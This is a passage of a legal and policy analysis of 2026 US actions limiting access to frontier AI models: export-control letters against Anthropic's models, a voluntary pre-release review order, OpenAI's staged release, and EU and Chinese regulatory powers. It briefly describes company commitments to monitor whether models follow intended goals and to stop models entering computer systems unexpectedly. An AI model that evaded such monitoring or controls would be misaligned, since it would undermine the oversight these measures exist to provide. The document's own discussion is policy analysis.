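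Rozenshtein also considers whether the model's answers could count as technology under the EAR. If an answer contains information needed to develop attack software that the EAR controls, the user has certainly received that information, so there is no doubt that it was released. This is a better argument for applying the controls to ordinary users, and it matches what officials feared. Harvard Law Review replies that the letter named the two models but no category of answer, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help to develop.

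Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so a rule against exporting dangerous answers would justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate those answers from the rest. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards could do this.

Harvard Law Review raises one more defence for Anthropic, an EAR exemption for software that is already widely distributed. This defence looks weak because the public could use Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic had a copy. Anthropic could hardly claim that it had distributed the software widely while also arguing that its users receive none.

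### Is hosted access an export?

The second objection is the strongest. Even if the model is controlled technology, a user with hosted access receives only its answers.

In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated a similar service, remote use of cloud software, as outside the export rules when the provider transfers no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Companies relied widely on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June, according to Mayer Brown.

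The text of the regulations is a further obstacle to restricting a model's use by foreign people inside the United States. The EAR's deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. *Above EAR99*, Berkeley Lab's guidance for researchers, notes that the rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form in which most people receive software. A company in New York can therefore give a Canadian employee a compiled program without making a deemed export. It would be strange for the rule to be stricter about letting her send questions to a program on someone else's computer.

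The government's best reply is that hosted access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce much of a model's ability this way, hosted access does transfer something valuable. Anthropic would have had trouble denying the risk, because it has often warned about distillation by Chinese laboratories. Harvard Law Review answers with the example of object code. Skilled people can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from it, but BIS still doesn't treat handing over object code as a deemed export.

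That comparison may understate the government's case, because distillation may now work better than reverse engineering usually does. But distillation takes far more requests than a single engineer makes when checking a bank's code. Limiting the volume of requests or monitoring them for suspicious patterns would address the problem much more directly than banning foreign users.

BIS could also say that its old opinions concerned storage and computing power, not a service that writes working attack code. It could add that an agency may revise its guidance, which is true, but revising a widely used interpretation in a private letter to one company gives everyone else no chance to adjust.

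In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that authority now. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because it has not become law and Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about existing law. WilmerHale reports that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, which is stronger evidence.

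### Can a military-intelligence rule support a worldwide ban?

The list in section 744.22 omits Canada, Britain, Japan and nearly all the other countries that lost access. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it says that using such a concern to require licences for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, was unprecedented.

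A defender of the order would argue that if BIS had banned only the listed countries, the people it most wanted to exclude could have evaded the ban most easily. Hosted services are easy to reach across borders. An intelligence officer can open an account from a third country or use somebody else's, and Anthropic could not verify nationality in June. The regulation partly accounts for this by covering some named military-intelligence bodies wherever they are located.

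This argument justifies some restriction beyond the listed countries, at least for a short emergency. It doesn't explain why the order made no exception for an allied government or for Anthropic's own staff, whose identities the company knew. The second letter corrected the mistake about staff after two weeks. The argument would also justify restricting Americans, since the same officer could use a false American identity, but no export rule would stop Anthropic from serving an American.

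The department could instead rely on section 4817, which is not limited to military intelligence, but it would then have to address the House members' point about notice and consultation.

Other statutes would not clearly have served the government better. Harvard Law Review discusses the president's sanctions powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Those powers cover services more easily than the EAR does. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may well protect a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before its text was public, called the framework at least "facially plausible". That seems right for the model's weights but too favorable for hosted access.

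### Congress asks for reasons

The House letter of 18 June came from two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked Lutnick twelve questions but did not say that the order was wrong. They requested answers by 26 June, with a classified session if necessary.

Besides the legal basis, the members asked what tests the department had relied on and who had run them. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws, so the answer would show whether the order addressed the capability or singled out a company. The members also asked whether officials had first sought a voluntary pause, and who in the administration would decide when access could resume.

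In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required, according to S&P Global. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part when BIS considers an application for an export licence, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval.

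Kessler's answer fits section 744.22(b), which authorises such letters. But it does not address the House members' reading of section 4817, that the statute itself requires consultation whatever the type of letter. If the department needed section 4817 to justify the worldwide scope, his answer leaves that scope without clear support.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. In S&P Global's account, he did not say what CAISI had found before the letter went out, so the claim cannot be independently checked from his testimony.

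Criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on model releases. Ami Bera, a Democrat, doubted that the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler told him that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the executive order of 2 June. That remark gives developers reason to treat the voluntary path as not fully optional, even if BIS never sends another letter.

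### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only court challenge described in these accounts came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had immediately lost access to Fable 5. In its complaint, quoted in CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind in AI cannot catch up later.

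Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. It argued that the order went beyond ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also claimed that the model and its answers were informational materials. Anthropic did not join the case. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, said he was suing because of the precedent and suggested the government could treat OpenAI or another developer the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

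Legion dropped its suit after the government lifted the order and Legion regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. By then, there was no order for a judge to set aside. A future order could also escape review if the government withdraws it within weeks, because an ordinary lawsuit takes much longer. A court could issue a preliminary ruling sooner, but customers would have to request one within days of the order.

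### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a public rule that covered models, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned the worldwide sale of advanced chips, with easier terms for allies and limits on how many chips other countries could buy. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to the BIS's official summary. The rule exempted open-weight models and would have required companies storing controlled weights abroad to meet security conditions, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

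The rule's control on weights was aimed at developers selling copies of a model or transferring them to a foreign data centre, so it would not have stopped the Canadian engineer from using Fable 5 through an app. It restricted users much less than the June order did, although it covered every developer whose model met the definition. Companies could also read the rule and object, and they did. The chipmaker Nvidia said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security.

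In a May 2025 press release, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. The rule stayed formally in place because an announcement does not repeal a regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's auditors in November 2025 whether the press release itself counted as a rule that the administration should have sent to Congress.

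BIS drafted a replacement and sent it to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). When the Amazon report reached officials in June, BIS had an unenforced rule about weights, no replacement, and the power to send letters. This partly explains why it sent a letter. It does less to excuse the lack of a rule, since the administration had had more than a year to write one.

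### The November rule on remote access to chips

In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and issued a new rule on remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale dates the new rule to 15 November and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) to 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect on publication, and the public has 60 days to comment.

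The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to buy. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give companies based in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units on BIS's scale of total processing performance, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a company export without a licence as a small order. A data centre already above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence if it wants to keep those customers. If a data centre cannot or will not say who its customers are, the exporter must presume a violation.

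A second part requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report to BIS every month.

The rule is relevant to the June order because both involve similar claims about remote access. BIS used to say that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. It now requires licences because of that service, although the Remote Access Security Act has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to do all of this.

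The chip rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order. A chip sent from the United States to Malaysia is an export in the ordinary sense, and BIS has long attached conditions to how buyers use what they import. The new rule extends those conditions to renting the chip out. In June, only prompts and answers had crossed a border. A court could uphold the chip rule and still reject the theory that using Fable 5 from Toronto is an export.

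The chip rule can restrict models in one case, by requiring a licence when a customer uses rented computing power to train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries. A developer that serves a model to Chinese companies from a data centre in Singapore could therefore create a licensing problem for the owner of the chips. This changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already refuse service to China.

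The rule also gives BIS a new power to send is-informed letters about chips, so it can still issue private orders even where it has published general rules. No comparable public rule exists for access to models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could create one by placing models above a stated technical threshold in 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a licence, though BIS would still have to show that hosted access is an export.

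## Review before release and customer lists agreed with government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, offering AI developers a milder arrangement than the order that followed ten days later. Developers can voluntarily show the government a powerful model before releasing it and work with officials to choose who gets it first. By the end of the month, OpenAI had withheld a new model from the public at the administration's request.

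### How the order came about

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can't impose duties on private companies unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. In early May the White House was considering an order that would have given the government a formal role in vetting all new models before sale. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models but not the power to block them.

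Trump planned to sign a version of the executive order on 21 May in front of technology executives. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text and feared it could endanger the US lead over China, according to KURV's *Trump Signs An Executive Order That Invites Vetting Of Top AI Models*. IAPP reports that the unsigned draft allowed for a 90-day government review, which the final version cut to 30 days. Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), treats the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

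### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a test and a procedure.

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark (a set of tasks for measuring and comparing models) for advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

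The wording does not make fully clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) assumes that the director designates individual models. That seems right, because developers can ask whether a particular model qualifies, and somebody has to answer. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the decision therefore goes to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is only consulted.

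The threshold depends entirely on cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category.

**The procedure.** A developer that takes part can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
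3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days in the order come before release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). News reports often describe them instead as the period before public release. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and allows the full 30 days, its trusted partners get the model on 31 March. The public might then wait another two weeks or two months, because the order doesn't limit the time between the two releases.

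The order also has no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq's analysis notes. It tells developers and officials to "collaborate" and gives the government no express veto, but it has no procedure for settling disagreements over a proposed partner.

Under the disclaimer in Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore can't cite Section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but they can still use other laws, because Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have. This is why the Commerce Department could require licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without contradicting the order.

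Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue based on the order alone.

### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework. OpenAI had a model ready in June.

Sol was the most capable of the three versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes it as the company's strongest model yet for cybersecurity, competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark while generating about a third as much output. OpenAI also judged that Sol was below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its published safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

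The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In April, by contrast, the White House had objected to wider access to a model that selected companies were already using.

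The source added that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. According to The Information, Altman told staff the same day that the company would start with a limited preview because the government had asked for one.

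The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to O'Brien. They could use GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not through ChatGPT. The limit also applied to the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI reported strong improvements in cyber capabilities for all three, which may be why they were all limited.

OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days later, after saying it had a green light from government leadership. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) quotes Altman on a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Altman did not describe any of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review made the model safer or only delayed it.

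### Did the government approve the customers?

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the preview partners' participation "has been shared with the government". O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that the Trump administration had approved these customers. Sharing a list does not establish approval, because a company can share one as a courtesy and disregard the government's response.

The evidence supports O'Brien's version, and most of it comes from OpenAI. In a memo to staff on 25 June, quoted by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The company also told Fortune that the first users were customers the government had approved (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). It said it had sent the government names and received feedback, and that it expected to add more customers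 the following week.

OpenAI's announcement was thus accurate but incomplete. OpenAI proposed the customers and the government cleared them. It is less clear how much officials changed the list, since none of these accounts mentions a rejected name. The accounts also don't cite a law that would have stopped OpenAI from serving a customer without clearance. The government's approval of Anthropic's customers that same day did have legal force, because Annex A exempted those customers from a licence requirement.

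### Gold Eagle

In July, CNBC's sources described a broader system, a new programme called Gold Eagle that would give a central government body the authority to decide which partners get new models (as summarised by Quartz, 2026). According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval.

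The White House has denied that it approves companies' releases. That could be literally true even if CNBC's sources were right, because the government can approve a model's first customers without formally approving its release.

Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. Executive Order 14409 creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but gives it no role in choosing customers. If Gold Eagle has the authority that CNBC's sources described, the administration has gone beyond the text of the order.

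Those sources were anonymous. The government takes part in reviewing applicants for Anthropic's highest tier of cyber access, which is firmer evidence that it still has a role.

### The unpublished framework

The White House says the agencies met the August deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is not, but the administration decided against publishing it.

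The next day White House staff went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Only participating companies will see the details, according to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders do not know what the threshold is, which partners will get models early or whether those partners could include a foreign government. The meeting also covered open-source models, but Axios' sources did not elaborate.

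Smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy, according to Fortune. It makes releases harder for them to plan. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A lab that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether it needs to allow for this. The order lets any developer ask the government about a model, but labs outside the process haven't seen the terms for doing so.

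CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the framework by 10 September, and Conner found that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Nobody outside the process can therefore check whether officials follow the rules that the country's largest developers have agreed to.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The government also tests models through an older arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements in 2024 with the centre that became CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to submit new models before release, as The Decoder reports in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

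The 2024 agreements gave NIST, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. As the service describes them, the agreements let government researchers test a model but not block its release. They did not require anyone to publish the test results.

CAISI could provide the technical judgement for decisions about access, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, pointed to it when Congress asked about Fable 5. But the centre has struggled for most of the year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it lost a new director within days in April. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

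The centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports, so it is hard to check whether officials are altering or muting its findings.

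Review is also technically difficult because many new models work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without further instructions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent completed its task can miss a serious mistake along the way. Thirty days is a short time to examine an agent's behaviour, particularly for a small team.

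### Testing in the United States before Britain

In September the administration asked that US agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute did. The institute's access to them was in doubt until October, when a British minister announced the return of that access.

A US request to test a model first can exclude the British institute when the schedule is tight, even if the US hasn't asked the company to exclude it. If US agencies take 30 days and the developer launches immediately afterwards, the institute has no time to test the model before release.

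Under the executive order, the government's access comes before that of "other trusted partners", which offers some support for putting US agencies first. The order does not settle whether a foreign testing body can be such a partner. When Axios asked in August whether any foreign government would qualify, the White House declined to comment and British officials did not reply.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

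On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on how the companies control their models. The signatories included Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*. Each company promised four layers of control and audit, including internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they follow their intended goals.

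At a meeting on 3 December, officials and companies added dates, which CNA reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
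| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). They will therefore do much of the standard-setting and compliance checking themselves. External auditors add some independence, but the Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

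These promises concern how companies supervise their models, not which customers get them. But the government could use a broken promise as grounds for restricting access. Lutnick had already reserved the option to do so if Anthropic broke its commitments of 30 June.

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027. They may replace a review framework that will be six months old by then. Jay Clayton leads the force, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Toh thinks this pushes aside AI's risks to privacy, civil rights and consumers.

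### What happens to a firm that declines

Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty for a developer that stays out of the framework. None of the accounts of the framework describes a company refusing to take part, so the evidence about what would happen if one did is indirect.

Kessler reminded Congress that his bureau had tools to use on companies that left the voluntary process. The June order had shown what those tools could do. OpenAI accepted the administration's request and could sell GPT-5.6 to everyone after 13 days. Anthropic, which by the administration's account had refused a similar request, lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it would lose less by cooperating than by refusing.

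But Anthropic is a poor example of a company that declined review. If the government approved Fable 5 before its release, as Reuters' source claimed, then Anthropic cooperated and still received the order, so a developer that goes through review cannot be sure that officials won't intervene afterwards. With an ordinary licence, the company would at least know what it was allowed to do.

A developer's risk also depends on how it operates. One that can identify its foreign users could comply with an export-control letter and keep serving Americans. An open-weight developer faces the most risk before it publishes a model, while it still controls the weights.

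A company might refuse to comply with the June order and go to court because the order's legal basis is weak. But even with a strong case, it would lose sales while it waited for a ruling, and the government could withdraw the letter before one came, as it did in Legion's case.

Companies also have ordinary reasons to take part, so joining does not necessarily mean that a company has given in to pressure. Participants get to see the framework, which three of them reviewed in draft, and can find out early whether a model is likely to cause concern. The Congressional Research Service expects closer security cooperation with government agencies, although companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing.

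Participation is voluntary in law, and probably also in practice for a company whose models are well below the threshold. But "voluntary" is misleading for an American developer that offers hosted access to a model as capable as Mythos. It may lawfully refuse, but it has to consider that the government recently forced a competitor to withdraw its best models within hours.

### The case for speed and flexibility

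White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the executive order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to IAPP. In a social media post quoted by KURV, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models and said that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". By this account, the government is concerned only with a few models that have unusual cyber capabilities.

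Timing is the best argument for this approach. Developers release new models every few months, far faster than Congress usually legislates. Agencies can revise a threshold as models improve, and Cooley's analysis suggests this is why the order requires them to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it. Early access also gives defenders a head start on attackers, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

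The GPT-5.6 release gives the administration some support. OpenAI released the model to the public after about two weeks. Altman had told the government that this was not his preferred arrangement, but in July he said that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next review to go more smoothly. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes a statement from Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, welcoming the order's voluntary and phased approach.

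There is also a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. If the NSA published its test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments might learn which capabilities worry the agency most. But this does not justify keeping the whole framework private, because officials could publish how they choose trusted partners and how long a decision should take without revealing the test questions.

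### The case against unwritten rules

Some critics broadly support the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called it "a step in the right direction" in an interview quoted by KURV. But he thought giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with. He named Anthropic as an example. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued the June order, although it did so under different powers and its motive remains in dispute.

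Others see a licensing system without the usual protections. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating a "backdoor licensing regime" out of existing powers. O'Brien quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, objecting that appointees were choosing who got the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight." A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had neither the published criteria nor the means of appeal that a formal licensing system would normally give a rejected applicant.

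The harm in that case was probably small, since other customers waited only 13 days. A longer review would give the chosen companies a larger advantage over their competitors. Nothing in these accounts shows that officials favoured their friends, but OpenAI has not named the approved customers, so an accusation of favouritism would be hard to prove or disprove.

The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that the system may be too weak. Dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

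The two criticisms are compatible. The system depends on informal pressure, so officials can press one company hard but have no duty to examine a similar model from another.

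## Effects abroad, other governments' powers and open-weight models

The June order cut off users in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. Some of those governments can restrict models themselves, but none could make Anthropic restore access to Fable 5. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were publishing models that anyone could download.

### Who lost access in June

The clearest documented case abroad is still that of Legion's developers in Canada. The order also affected the European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, which carries a Financial Times report. The Commission said it was assessing what the order meant for its citizens.

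The British MP and former armed forces minister Al Carns said that researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. Bracy quotes him in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* but names no hospital or company. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so a hospital pilot of that model could hardly have got far.

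Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, was more concerned about cyber defence. She told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because they kept the models from allied governments just when those governments were supposed to be using them defensively. The security experts who wrote to the administration in June also said that defenders had lost the best models, but they argued in the same letter that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. If so, defenders abroad could have done much of the same work with other models, perhaps more slowly.

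The shutdown probably did modest direct harm to most foreign users, because Anthropic switched off only its two newest models and Fable 5 was back after 19 days. Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad, and the National Law Review still described it as limited to approved US institutions after Fable 5 had returned.

The order did more lasting damage to customers' confidence that they could rely on American models. Bracy reports that Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised companies to include the sudden loss of an AI model in their business continuity plans.

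### What allied governments said and bought

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron raised the matter over lunch with President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, said that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

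There is less evidence that governments changed what they buy. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed a package to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI, and Canada had published a strategy promising more choice of AI tools. Both came before the order, so they reflect an existing worry about dependence on the United States rather than a response to the shutdown. None of these accounts describes a government cancelling a contract because of the shutdown.

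Governments that want to switch also have few alternatives. The National Law Review says about nine-tenths of frontier AI computing power is in American or Chinese hands. It says France's Mistral is the only developer elsewhere consistently described as near the frontier, but that even Mistral's flagship is a strong open-weight model rather than a frontier one. Many national projects start from someone else's model. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base.

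The National Law Review concludes that such projects remain dependent because they inherit the legal risks of the original model. They do inherit those risks, but a government that has downloaded a model escapes the problem Macron described, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy on Singapore's own servers. The government does give up capability if the best models are available only as hosted services.

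### How the EU can restrict a model

The EU can keep a model off its own market. The AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and the Act gives it these powers:

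1. **Request information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and other information it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model.** Under Article 92, it can test the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or to the source code.
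3. **Order measures.** Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fine the provider.** Under Article 101, a provider that breaks its duties, refuses access or ignores an order, whether intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

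For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. For one with €200 million, it would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

The Commission can talk to the provider before ordering anything. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine. This procedure protects a company much better than the June order did, but it would be much slower in an emergency.

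Accounts of the access disputes of 2026 mention no restriction or fine under these articles. The Commission can request documents or begin an evaluation without announcing it, so it may have taken these earlier steps privately.

These powers would not have helped European users in June even if they had been in force. The Commission can forbid the sale of a model in the EU, but it cannot order an American company to supply one against a US prohibition. Europeans can therefore use a hosted American model only if both the US government and the Commission allow it.

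### China's approval regime

China controls models twice, when a service opens to the public at home and when the technology goes abroad.

The domestic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. They do not apply to research or company use that isn't open to the public.

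The developer first tests its own model. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance for these tests, TC260-003, in February 2024. It called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breach of trade secrets. At least 90% of the answers in a random sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

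The developer then sends its assessment, with details of its training data and blocked keywords, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national office. An approved service receives a filing number. The developer cannot lawfully open the service without completing this procedure, so it works as a licence, although its Chinese name means "filing". A company that builds an app on an approved model goes through a shorter local registration.

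China's rules also restrict foreign models. The Cyberspace Administration can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the Interim Measures. Under the 2024 guidance, companies building public services on someone else's model were to use one that had completed the filing. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve China, independently of these rules.

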